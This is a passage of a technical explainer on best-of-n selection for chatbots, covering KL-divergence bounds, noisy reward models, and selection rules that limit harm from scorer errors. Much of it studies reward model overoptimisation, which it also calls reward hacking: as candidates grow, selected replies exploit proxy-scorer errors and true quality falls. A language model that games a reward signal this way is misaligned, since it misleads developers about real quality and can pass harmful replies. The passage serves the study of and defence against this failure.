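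The ranks make this easy to calculate. In the base chatbot every rank is equally likely, so its density is 1 everywhere. After selection the density at rank t is n·t^(n−1), the derivative of t^n. The logarithm of the ratio is ln n + (n − 1)·ln t, and the average of ln t for the largest of n ranks is −1/n. Putting these together gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

or 0.64 nats for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. It grows slowly, because four times as many candidates never add more than ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

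Beirami's team showed that this expression is only an upper limit, although researchers had used it for years as if it were exact. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), for example, used it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to place best-of-n on the same charts as reinforcement learning. In the team's counterexample, a chatbot has two possible replies, each with probability 1/2, and the second scores higher. The first reply is selected only if all n candidates are copies of it, which has probability 1/2^n. With 4 candidates, the true KL divergence is 0.46 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula. With 64, it is 0.69, compared with 3.17. As n increases, the true value never exceeds ln 2, while the formula's value grows without limit. The win rate levels off at 75%, because half of the base chatbot's replies are already the preferred one and tie with it.

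The derivation fails here because it assumes that a higher rank always means a different reply. If there are only two possible replies, ranks 0.6 and 0.99 can belong to the same one. Once selection nearly always returns the top-scoring reply, adding candidates has almost no effect. If the base chatbot gives that reply with probability ε, the KL divergence levels off at ln(1/ε).

The formula is usually close for long replies. Beirami and colleagues proved that its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where n is the number of candidates and δ is the probability of the chatbot's most likely reply. With 16 candidates, the error is below 0.005 nats if no reply has a probability above 1 in 100,000. If the most likely reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit on the error is 0.48 nats, about a quarter of the formula's value. The formula is less accurate for short factual answers. When they asked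 Google's Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula's value was far too high once there were about 20 candidates. They also proposed an estimate based on the selected reply's probability, and it followed the true value closely in their tests.

The correction favours best-of-n, because older charts that plot quality against the formula overstate how much selection changed the chatbot's replies. Any advantage they show for best-of-n over reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence is, if anything, too small. Later theory has adopted the correction. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as an upper limit in a proof that connects best-of-n with reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

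Best-of-n's win rate is also close to the highest possible for its KL divergence. Without ties, the best of 16 wins 94.12% of the time by the scorer's ratings, and no method with the same KL divergence could exceed 94.13%. Beirami's team compared it with a rule that draws replies one at a time until one clears a score threshold. At the same KL divergence, that rule wins 92.0% of the time but needs only 6.3 draws on average instead of 16. A developer who cares more about reducing computation than about staying close to the base chatbot might reasonably prefer the threshold rule.

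### What happens to variety

Selecting from n candidates can make a reply at most n times as likely to be shown, because the reply has to be among the candidates and each candidate has only the original probability of being that reply. With 16 candidates, the chance of a one-in-a-million reply can rise to at most 16 in a million. The same limit applies to any kind of reply, such as replies that contain a joke.

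There is no matching limit on how much rarer a kind of reply can become. Suppose the scorer ranks every joking reply below every serious one, and the chatbot jokes half the time. The user sees a joke only if all the candidates are jokes, which happens 6% of the time with 4 candidates and once in 65,536 times with 16. The table compares this case with two others.

| Kind of reply | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
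|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the lower half of the scores | 50% | 6% | 0.0015% | almost 0% |
| Rare, but always scores highest | 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| Spread evenly over the scores | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The second row uses the same calculation as the faulty safety filter, with the formula 1 − 0.95^n. With 16 candidates, something the base chatbot does one time in twenty appears in about 56% of the chosen replies. The third row covers differences between replies that are unrelated to their scores. Selection doesn't change how common these are, however large n is. For example, if a scorer gives two equally good recipes the same score, selection won't favour either one.

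Selection can therefore reduce variety or increase it, and KL divergence doesn't distinguish between the two. In the two-reply example, 16 candidates give a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, and the chance that two users who send the same message get different replies falls from 50% to 0.003%. For the rare kind in the table, 12 candidates give almost the same KL divergence, 0.71 nats, counting only the two kinds, but the chance that two users get different kinds rises from 10% to 50%. As n grows further, the rare kind makes up most of the selected replies and that chance falls, to 7% with 64 candidates.

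Gao and colleagues make the related point that, when methods are compared, a chatbot can change in ways unrelated to the scores, which raises the KL divergence without making the replies any better. A small, well-aimed change can also alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Researchers have to measure directly whether real chatbots lose or gain variety through selection.

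### How much of the gain is real

So far the scorer has been judging its own work. To see what users gain, one needs a model of its mistakes, and the simplest treats the score as true quality plus random noise:

score = X + Z

Here X is the reply's true quality and Z is independent noise. If both have normal distributions, the expected true quality of a reply with a given score is

average quality + (score − average score) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

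where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction at the end is the share of the apparent gain that is real. With no noise it is 1. When noise and quality vary equally, it is 1/2, because a high score is as likely to come from luck as from merit.

The gain from selection depends on how far the best of n normal draws lies above the average. This distance is 1.03 standard deviations for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64, so each fourfold increase adds less. With a perfect scorer, choosing the best of 16 replies therefore raises true quality by 1.77 standard deviations.

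If the scores include noise with the same variance as quality, they spread √2 times as widely as quality does, so the best score is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 quality standard deviations above average. Only half of that lead reflects better quality, so the true gain is 1.25 standard deviations, which is still 71% of the perfect scorer's gain. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the apparent gain is real, and the true gain falls to 0.88.

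In this model, adding candidates never lowers expected quality. Gao and colleagues derived the formula by assuming that true quality is normally distributed and that the noise is either normally distributed or confined to a narrow range. The formula couldn't fully explain their simulated tests, in which true quality eventually fell as the score kept rising. They concluded that either the noise violated the formula's assumptions or something besides noise contributed to the fall.

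The size of the rare, extreme errors matters most. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) generalises part of Gao's result to any independent error with a "light" tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, falls to zero as t grows. Under that condition, choosing replies with ever higher scores raises true quality without limit. Normally distributed errors meet the condition, but errors that are occasionally enormous do not.

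### Why more candidates can make replies worse

A scorer's few large errors reach the user more often as the number of candidates, n, grows, as a safety filter's do. Suppose the scorer is exactly right about 99% of replies. The other 1% contain a feature it overrates, so they all score about 10 standard deviations above average, although they are no better or worse than usual. Whenever the candidates include any of these replies, one of them is chosen.

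| Candidates | Win rate by the scorer | True win rate | True gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 79% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 94% | 88% | 1.50 |
| 64 | 98% | 75% | 1.23 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 54% | 0.22 |

The true gain peaks at 1.53 with about 23 candidates and then drops towards zero. The scorer's own numbers show no sign of this drop, and a standard accuracy test would hardly help, since this scorer orders 99% of random pairs correctly. Liu and colleagues similarly describe the general problem as the scorer's error on the winning reply, which can be large even if the average error is small.

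The errors can be less dramatic than this. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) studied questions with right and wrong answers. They modeled the scores of correct answers as a normal distribution with average μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and the scores of wrong answers as another with μ_w and σ_w. Going from one candidate to two helps if the scorer ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one more than half the time. With normal scores, that only requires μ_c to be higher than μ_w.

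With many candidates, the spread takes over. The best of n draws lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above its group's average, so the group with the wider spread eventually produces the top score. If wrong answers have the lower average but the wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at around

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

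If the average gap is 1 and the spread for correct answers is 1, the crossing comes at about 7 candidates when the spread for wrong answers is 1.5, and at about 3,000 when that spread is 1.25. A developer would struggle to guess n* in advance because it is so sensitive to the spread. It is also only a rough crossing point, not the exact best n.

Yano and colleagues therefore estimate it from the scores. Their method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the candidates' scores, assumes that the higher one belongs to correct answers, and stops drawing candidates when the formula predicts that more would do harm. The method would be harder to apply to conversational replies, which don't divide neatly into right and wrong. For these replies too, accuracy on a benchmark that counts correctly ordered pairs predicts the benefit of a second candidate well but doesn't reliably predict what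 happens at n = 256.

### Is best-of-n the best use of an imperfect scorer?

If too many candidates can make the chosen reply worse, a developer can use a moderate n. Two recent papers, both co-authored by Adam Block, reach different conclusions about whether best-of-n is then as good as any other method, because they measure quality and error differently.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure true quality in points on a fixed scale. They define the scorer's error, ε, as the square root of the average squared difference between score and true quality, over replies from the base chatbot. They define regret as the average quality of a better target chatbot's replies minus that of the selected replies.

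The target has to be within reach. Huang's team captures this with a number called coverage, C, which is how many times likelier the target is than the base chatbot to write a given reply, averaged over the target's replies. If C is large, the base chatbot rarely writes what the target would. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constant factors, the regret of best-of-n is at most

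C · ln(1/ε) / n + √n · ε

once n is large enough relative to C. The first term is the risk of never drawing a good reply, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the cost of the scorer's errors. It follows from the limit on how common selection can make a reply. If no reply becomes more than n times as likely, the average squared error on selected replies is at most n times ε², and its square root is √n · ε.

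The best n balances the two terms and makes the regret proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues proved that no choice of n does better in the worst case. They also proved that a more elaborate method reduces the regret to about √C · ε, the lowest that any method can guarantee. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times ε, so the regret of the two methods could differ tenfold.

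The exception to this result is that best-of-n also achieves a regret proportional to ε if there is a modest limit on how much likelier the target is to write every reply, not just the average one. For language models, that limit is usually enormous. A target that is just 5% likelier to choose each of 200 tokens is about 17,000 times likelier to write the whole reply.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring quality in points. Reward models learn from comparisons, so nobody ever observes a reply's true number of points. Doubling all the scores also changes ε, although best-of-n still picks the same replies. They instead measure quality by the true win rate against the base chatbot, and the scorer's error by e, the share of pairs of base-chatbot replies that it puts in the wrong order. The regret, now a shortfall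 in win rate, is at most about

n · e · ln(1/e) + (the target's probability beyond reach)

The last term is the part of the target's probability that exceeds m times the base chatbot's, where m = n / ln(1/e). Sriraman and Block also proved that no method can beat a well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. By the same measure, Huang's more elaborate method can do arbitrarily worse than the best alternative. The proof that nothing beats best-of-n assumes that no single reply has a noticeable probability, which is reasonable for essays but not for one-word answers.

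Both theorems can be true because one concerns average quality and the other concerns win rate. If the scorer misjudges very rare replies whose true quality is extreme, the average quality can change a great deal, and Huang's worst case relies on errors of this kind. The win rate barely changes, because each comparison counts as one win or loss, however good or bad the reply is.

Both papers find that best-of-n gets worse when n is too large, and that with a well-chosen n it is optimal for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. Sriraman and Block point out that in Huang's experiments, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the more elaborate method.

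"Optimal" is a weak guarantee here, however. A win rate can't fall short by more than 100 percentage points, so the bound is informative only if e is well below 1/n. For 16 candidates, the scorer would have to get fewer than 1 pair in 16 wrong. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the best of five trained reward models got 34% of pairs of the chatbot's own replies wrong, measured against a larger reward model's rankings. At that error rate, the theorem guarantees nothing even for three candidates. Selection may still help, as it does in the noise model, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

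For everyday requests, the win rate seems the better measure, since it matches how people compare replies. But it is a bad measure of harm, because a reply that leads someone to take an overdose counts as one loss, the same as a dull reply. A system that gives slightly better answers 99 times and dangerous advice once can have a 99% win rate. Huang's average and warning about rare errors are more relevant to harmlessness.

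### Selection rules that tolerate more candidates

Each group of theorists also proposes a way to draw many candidates without giving the scorer's worst errors more and more influence. In Sriraman and Block's method, the simplest, the system draws N replies and shows one at random from the top 1/M of them. With N = 160 and M = 16, it picks from the ten highest-scoring replies. However large N becomes, no reply is much more than M times as likely as it would be without selection. In the example where 1% of replies fool the scorer, best-of-256 had a true win rate of 54%. Picking at random from the top sixteenth of a very large set would give about 90%, slightly higher than best-of-n reaches with any n. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method where developers can tune n.

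Huang's method also picks at random, but it favours higher scores. It uses one batch of replies to find a cut-off. Replies below the cut-off are never chosen, and the chance of choosing a reply above it is proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. A setting called β controls how cautious the choice is. For four replies with scores of 1.6, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.8, a β of 0.5 gives a cut-off of 0.17, and the first three replies have chances of about 72%, 22% and 7%. A β of 0.2 raises the cut-off to 0.8, so the top reply is always chosen. The full method then draws a second batch and accepts or rejects each reply according to these odds.

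A third approach still picks the reply with the highest score but corrects the scores first. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on typical replies to predict the reward model's internal activity. The network predicts badly when a reply is unusual, and the system subtracts a penalty proportional to the error from that reply's score. Under strong assumptions, in a simplified model with linear rewards, they prove that this beats ordinary best-of-n by a margin that grows with the number of candidates, n, roughly as √(ln n). In a test on school mathematics problems with 512 candidates, accuracy was 81% with the penalty and 72% without it.

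The penalty counts against any unusual reply, so it could also remove an original reply that the scorer had rated correctly. This is a drawback for a chatbot meant to offer varied replies. Mathematics tests can't detect it because they only check the final answer.

### A perfect ranker is ideal for selection but can be a poor teacher

None of these difficulties arise if the scorer ranks every pair of replies correctly. Razin and colleagues give a short proof that no other scorer then gives a higher average quality. In any candidate set, the reply with the highest score is also the one with the highest true quality, so another scorer can at best pick an equally good reply.

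The proof does not extend to nearly perfect scorers, as the scorer with 99% accuracy showed. It also does not extend to reinforcement learning, where the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot according to how much better one reply scores than another. If three replies have true scores of 0, 1 and 2 and a reward model gives them 0, 0.001 and 0.002, the order is perfect but the algorithm barely adjusts the chatbot. Razin's team proved that the minimum time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. They also proved, for a simplified chatbot, that training with a perfect ranker can be far slower than training with a scorer that gets almost every pair wrong but scores one good reply well above the rest.

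They then tested this on Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A larger reward model supplied the true scores, and the researchers compressed these to make a reward model that ranked replies perfectly but scored them almost the same. Training with it improved the chatbot much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models whose scores were further apart. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect models worked better than the true scores. With longer training, the imperfect models' advantage faded, as true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Best-of-n with the compressed scores would have picked the best candidate every time.

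## Simulated tests in which a larger model stands in for people

In the Pythia experiment, a larger reward model defined what counted as a good reply. Other researchers use the same method to find how many candidates an imperfect scorer can choose from before its picks get worse. This lets them test far larger sets of candidates than people could grade, but the results depend on how well the larger model's scores match human judgement.

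### How the tests work

The larger model, known as the gold reward model, takes the place of human judges throughout the experiment:

1. The base chatbot writes pairs of replies to many prompts. The gold reward model scores them, and the higher-scoring reply in each pair counts as the preferred one.
2. A smaller model, the proxy reward model, learns from these pairs as it would from human choices.
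3. The base chatbot writes n replies to each test prompt, and the system selects the one with the highest proxy score.
4. The gold reward model scores the selected reply.

A developer would have only the proxy score to judge how good the replies are. The gold score measures their quality by the standard of the experiment.

Researchers use this design mainly because it costs less than paying people. The differences between one n and the next are small, so a reliable curve takes a huge number of judgements. Because the judge is cheap, researchers can also draw one large pool of replies per prompt, score all of them, and calculate how often each reply would win in a random subset of size n. One pool then gives results for every n up to the size of the pool. Using this method, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, scored 8,192 replies to each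 of 128 test prompts, just over a million in total.

The gold reward model has faults of its own. If both reward models score long answers too highly, length counts as quality in the experiment, and the results don't show the error. Gao and colleagues describe this gap between the labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work.

In one example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the system selected "A sponge", which is the right answer. With 30 it selected a remark about stirring liquids, and with 100 a description of a tornado. The gold reward model scored the sponge at 0.48 and rightly scored the other two lower, at −0.15 and −0.34. But with 30,000 candidates the system selected a description of a pothole, which the gold reward model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

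### Quality rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most tests used a base chatbot with 1.2 billion.

As n grew, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. The researchers found that a short formula described the gold score:

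R = d(a − b·d)

Here R is the average gold score of the selected replies minus the base chatbot's average. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which the researchers calculated as ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants a and b depend on the proxy reward model. Because the KL formula gives only an upper limit, d is best read as a rescaled n, but this doesn't make the curve worse at predicting R for each n. The researchers chose the formula for R using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on new data up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted well.

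The a·d part is the gain from selection. The b·d² part is the damage, which starts small and grows faster. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), and disappears at twice that distance. Because d grows so slowly with n, the decline is gradual. Suppose that a particular scorer's peak comes at 100 candidates. The formula then gives these values:

| Candidates | Distance d | Share of the peak gain |
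|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 66% |
| 16 | 1.35 | 92% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 56% |

In this example, choosing from 16 candidates works as well as choosing from 1,000 and takes a small fraction of the computation. A developer who goes slightly past the number of candidates, n, at which quality peaks loses almost nothing, and the selected replies remain better than unselected ones until n reaches about five million.

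Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy learns to score length highly. Strong selection then picks answers so long that the extra length no longer helps, though their scores keep rising. Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall, because in the simple noise model adding candidates never makes the result worse.

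A base chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion, because it started from better replies. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is weak evidence that a stronger chatbot doesn't need a smaller n, since it comes from only two sizes.

With reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell, as it did with selection. The two methods gave similar results at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score. The decline therefore comes from relying on the proxy score, and developers can't avoid it just by switching methods.

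### Larger scorers and more comparisons

A larger proxy reward model makes selection safer. In the 2022 experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. Halving b, with a unchanged, doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which the peak occurs. A peak at 100 candidates would then move to about five million.

More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. On a measure of prediction error where guessing gives 0.693, a proxy reached 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones before they began to improve, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding contradicted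 other results inside OpenAI and might be an accident of their set-up. They also found no simple rule for how a and b change with the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues ran a test in September 2026 with much newer models. The gold reward model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and another Qwen3 model wrote the replies. The researchers took 1,000 real user prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, about a third of them on coding, and made 300 pairs of replies to each. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and looked for the n, up to 8,192, that gave each proxy its highest average gold score.

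The best achievable gain followed a straight line when plotted against √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this line accounted for 99.2% of the variation between ten training runs, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. The line also fit well down to 600 comparisons, which makes a sharp threshold at 2,000 unlikely.

Returns diminish quickly on this curve. Half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000. Another gain as large as the second half would take about 15 million comparisons, if the curve holds that far.

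The square root is less certain than the diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in ln M fit almost as well (99.0%), and it fit very slightly better when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. With the larger proxies and clean labels, the square-root version fit better by a statistically significant margin. A developer would expect roughly the same benefit from buying more labels under either version.

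The experiment also can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to all 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement the curve shows as M grows may come from variety. If so, a developer would do better to collect a few comparisons on each of many prompts.

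### What the data law implies for n

The curve agrees with a theoretical law, in which the gain from selection grows as

√( min(ln M, K) )

where K is the KL budget, meaning how far selection may move the replies away from the base chatbot's. Whichever is smaller, ln M or K, sets the limit. A large n is wasted on a scorer with little training data, and a well-trained scorer is wasted on a small n.

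The argument behind it is short. Imagine a vast collection of possible replies whose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of them is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so on average at most 2pM of those are relevant. The data contain no information about any other reply, so choosing one of those gives only average quality. The most that selection can do is find the best of the relevant replies in the data, and the best of m normal draws lies, on average, no more than σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. The KL budget imposes a separate limit of σ√(2K). Together these give

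gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)) )

Aouad and colleagues also show that a system can come close to this limit. It compares every pair in a set of √(2M) replies, which takes about M comparisons and gives the full ranking, then picks the best relevant reply. Its gain has the same form, with ln(p√(2M)) in place of ln(1 + 2pM). For large M, the two limits differ by a factor of at most about 1.4. Noisy labels change the constants but not the form.

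For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so under the law, the useful number of candidates depends on the amount of data. Doubling n requires twice as many comparisons if the upper limit is the right guide, and four times as many if the lower limit is.

A factor of 1.4 in the gain corresponds to a wide range in n. Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons and 1% of replies are relevant to a given prompt. The lower limit is then about 20 candidates and the upper limit about 16,000. Nobody knows p for a real chatbot, and it has to account for everything a reward model learns that carries over to new replies, which the simple picture otherwise leaves out. The law is more useful for planning data collection than for setting n.

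The experiment also doesn't give developers a way to find the best n. The researchers found it by looking at gold scores, which developers don't have. The closest substitute would be to have people judge selected replies at a few values of n.

### Harm with 4, 16 or 32 candidates

Candidate sets in the thousands are far larger than a live chatbot could practically generate. Anthropic usually drew 16 replies and Sparrow drew 8. In the simulations, average quality is usually still rising at these sizes as candidates are added, if the scorer is reasonably good.

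With noisy labels, best-of-n starts getting worse at a smaller number of candidates. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier simulation by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, about as much disagreement as real annotators show. Best-of-n got worse beyond 16 candidates in that simulation, so a developer with ordinary human labels has some reason to stop at 16.

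Their own experiment shows how much the result depends on the scorer. They drew 128 replies to each prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model and used each of five public reward models to select one. Another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, supplied the gold scores. For prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness datasets, the table gives each scorer's rank correlation with the gold reward model (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) and how often the selected reply beat a random one.

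| Scorer | Harmlessness: correlation | Harmlessness: win rate | Helpfulness: correlation | Helpfulness: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 47% | 0.38 | 76% |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 54% | 0.50 | 85% |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 72% | 0.34 | 77% |
| OASST | 0.37 | 73% | 0.39 | 76% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 93% | 0.75 | 99% |

SHP-Large is usable for scoring helpfulness, but on harmlessness prompts, selecting replies with it did slightly worse than picking at random. A developer who tested it only on ordinary requests would have missed this. With RM-Mistral-7B, even choosing among 128 candidates brought a large gain on both kinds of prompt, so whether a given number of candidates is safe depends on the scorer.

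Selection can also do damage on some prompts even as average quality rises. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, tested a small model with 270 million parameters that continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the gold standard, and a continuation was acceptable if the classifier rated it more positive than negative. As the number of candidates went from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of unacceptable continuations that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 to 210. On a hard prompt nearly all the candidates are bad, so extra ones mostly add chances for a scoring mistake, as with a faulty safety filter.

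This is the clearest sign of harm at an n that a chatbot might use in practice, though film reviews are very different from conversation.

### Averaging several scorers

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. A reply that one model overrates by accident will probably get an ordinary score from the others, so it is no longer chosen.

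The method reduces only the errors that the models don't share. In the simple noise model, with as much noise as true variation in quality, the highest-scoring of 16 replies is 1.25 standard deviations better than average. Averaging four scorers with independent errors would raise that to 1.58. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the figure is 1.39, and adding more scorers could not raise it above 1.44.

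Reward models trained on the same comparisons are bound to share some mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of such ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues report in the title of theirs that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", another name for overoptimisation. Using four scorers also quadruples the scoring work for each candidate. With 4 or 8 candidates and a good reward model, the extra scoring probably helps little, because the candidates rarely include a reply extreme enough to fool one scorer badly.

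### Penalising unusual replies

Regularised best-of-n keeps a single scorer and subtracts a penalty from each score before choosing. Ichihara and colleagues compared several penalties, all with 128 candidates. One depends on how much a reply differs in meaning from the other candidates:

score − β · (average distance to the other candidates)

The researchers computed the distances with a text-embedding model, which turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and they tuned it on separate prompts.

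This rule beat ordinary best-of-n on harmlessness prompts 62% of the time with SHP-Large as the scorer and 57% with SHP-XL. With RM-Mistral-7B it won 49.9% of the time, so it made no difference. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving a bad scorer less influence. Picking the most typical candidate without any reward model also beat SHP-Large's choice on these prompts 57% of the time.

A simpler rule subtracts β divided by the reply's length, which penalizes very short replies. It did about as well as ordinary best-of-n or better with every scorer and dataset, winning between 49.9% and 54.8% of comparisons. The simulation can't show whether people would agree, because the gold reward model may score long replies too highly.

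A penalty based on how unlikely the base chatbot was to produce a reply did badly. With SHP-XL on helpfulness prompts, it won only 14% of comparisons with ordinary best-of-n. Ichihara and colleagues point out that language models give short texts higher probabilities, so this penalty can favour short replies regardless of quality.

Yu and colleagues' pessimism method (April 2026) instead measures unusualness from the reward model's internal activity. They trained the penalty on school mathematics problems and tested it on those and on two harder collections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

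| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On the mixed reasoning problems, choosing by the reward model's score did very badly at 512 candidates. The penalty recovered part of the loss, but ignoring the reward model and picking the least unusual reply worked much better. As with SHP-Large, the remedy helped most where the scorer was worst. At the best n, the gain from the combined score was much smaller, about three percentage points or less, so a developer who already keeps n moderate has less to gain.

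Part of the effect may also be specific to mathematics tests. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000 replies, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer was easy to recognise as unusual because it lacked the final line required by the instructions. Ordinary conversation doesn't require such a line, so bad replies may be harder to detect there.

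### Choosing with some randomness

Soft best-of-n gives every candidate a chance of being selected. The chance is proportional to

e^(r/λ)

where r is the candidate's score and λ sets how strongly high scores count. For scores of 1.6, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.8 and a λ of 0.5, the chances are about 82%, 11%, 6% and 1%. A λ close to zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives a random choice.

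The soft rule that Ichihara and colleagues tested on general instructions won only 5% to 28% of comparisons with ordinary best-of-n, and with most of the scorers it did worse than a random choice. One likely reason is that it also weighted each candidate by its probability under the base chatbot. The base chatbot had already generated the candidates according to those probabilities, so the rule counted the probabilities twice.

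Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of caution differs from prompt to prompt. Their rule, published in March, gives a candidate with a score r between 0 and 1 the weight

(1 + (α − 1) · r/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

This is the soft rule when α is close to 1. When α is 2, the weight rises in a straight line with the score, much as in Huang's cautious method. With λ = 0.1, a reply scoring 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 under the soft rule, but only 1.7 times when α is 2.

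The system sets α by looking at the top scores. It takes the K highest, where K is about √n, and measures how far each one closes the gap between the next score down and the maximum of 1:

κ = average of ln( (1 − r_next) / (1 − r_i) )

Here r_i is one of the top K scores and r_next is the score just below them. Then α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ. Suppose there are nine candidates, so K is 3, and κ₀ is 0.1. If the four best scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, κ is 0.92 and α is 1.90, which makes the selection cautious. If they are 0.60, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.50, κ is 0.12 and α is 1.55, which favours the top reply more. The reasoning is that when many replies score near the maximum, aggressive selection can gain little but still exposes the system to the scorer's errors.

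The researchers compared the rules on AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 general instructions, with up to 1,024 candidate replies per instruction. A reward model trained on human choices gave the gold scores. As n grew, ordinary and soft best-of-n improved at first and then declined. The cautious method never declined but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails kept its gains at large n and reached a higher gold score than the cautious method. In some of the mathematics and multiple-choice tests, it only matched whichever of the other rules was better.

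When n is small, the rule estimates κ from very few scores. With 16 candidates it uses four, and in theory the typical error of such an estimate is half of κ. Hsu and colleagues say that the estimate can be unreliable below about 50 candidates. The decline that the rule is meant to prevent also occurs at large n, so there is no clear reason to use the rule in a chatbot that draws 4 or 8 replies.

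### Declining to answer

All of these rules still show something, even if every candidate is bad. Ordinary comparisons can't solve this, because they only teach a scorer which of two replies is better. Rho and Lee therefore give the judge a further option, which is to reject all the replies. The reward model learns to score each reply relative to that option:

score = ln( P(judge picks the reply) / P(judge rejects them all) )

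A score above zero means the judge would accept the reply more often than it would reject everything. This score can be interpreted on its own, unlike an ordinary preference score.

The highest of many scores is more likely than a single score to exceed zero by luck, so the researchers raise the cut-off as the number of candidates, n, grows. They collect scores on hard prompts, where the model almost never writes an acceptable reply, and set the cut-off so that the best of n replies passes no more often than a single reply would pass a cut-off of zero. If 95% of single replies to these prompts score below zero, the cut-off for 16 candidates sits at the 99.7th percentile of their scores. In the film-review test, the cut-off was already 0.26 for 4 candidates, and it rose to 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

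The system first drew 16 candidates and stopped if the best one passed. Otherwise it drew another 16 and applied the higher cut-off. The number of unacceptable replies that got through fell 70%, from 210 to 63.

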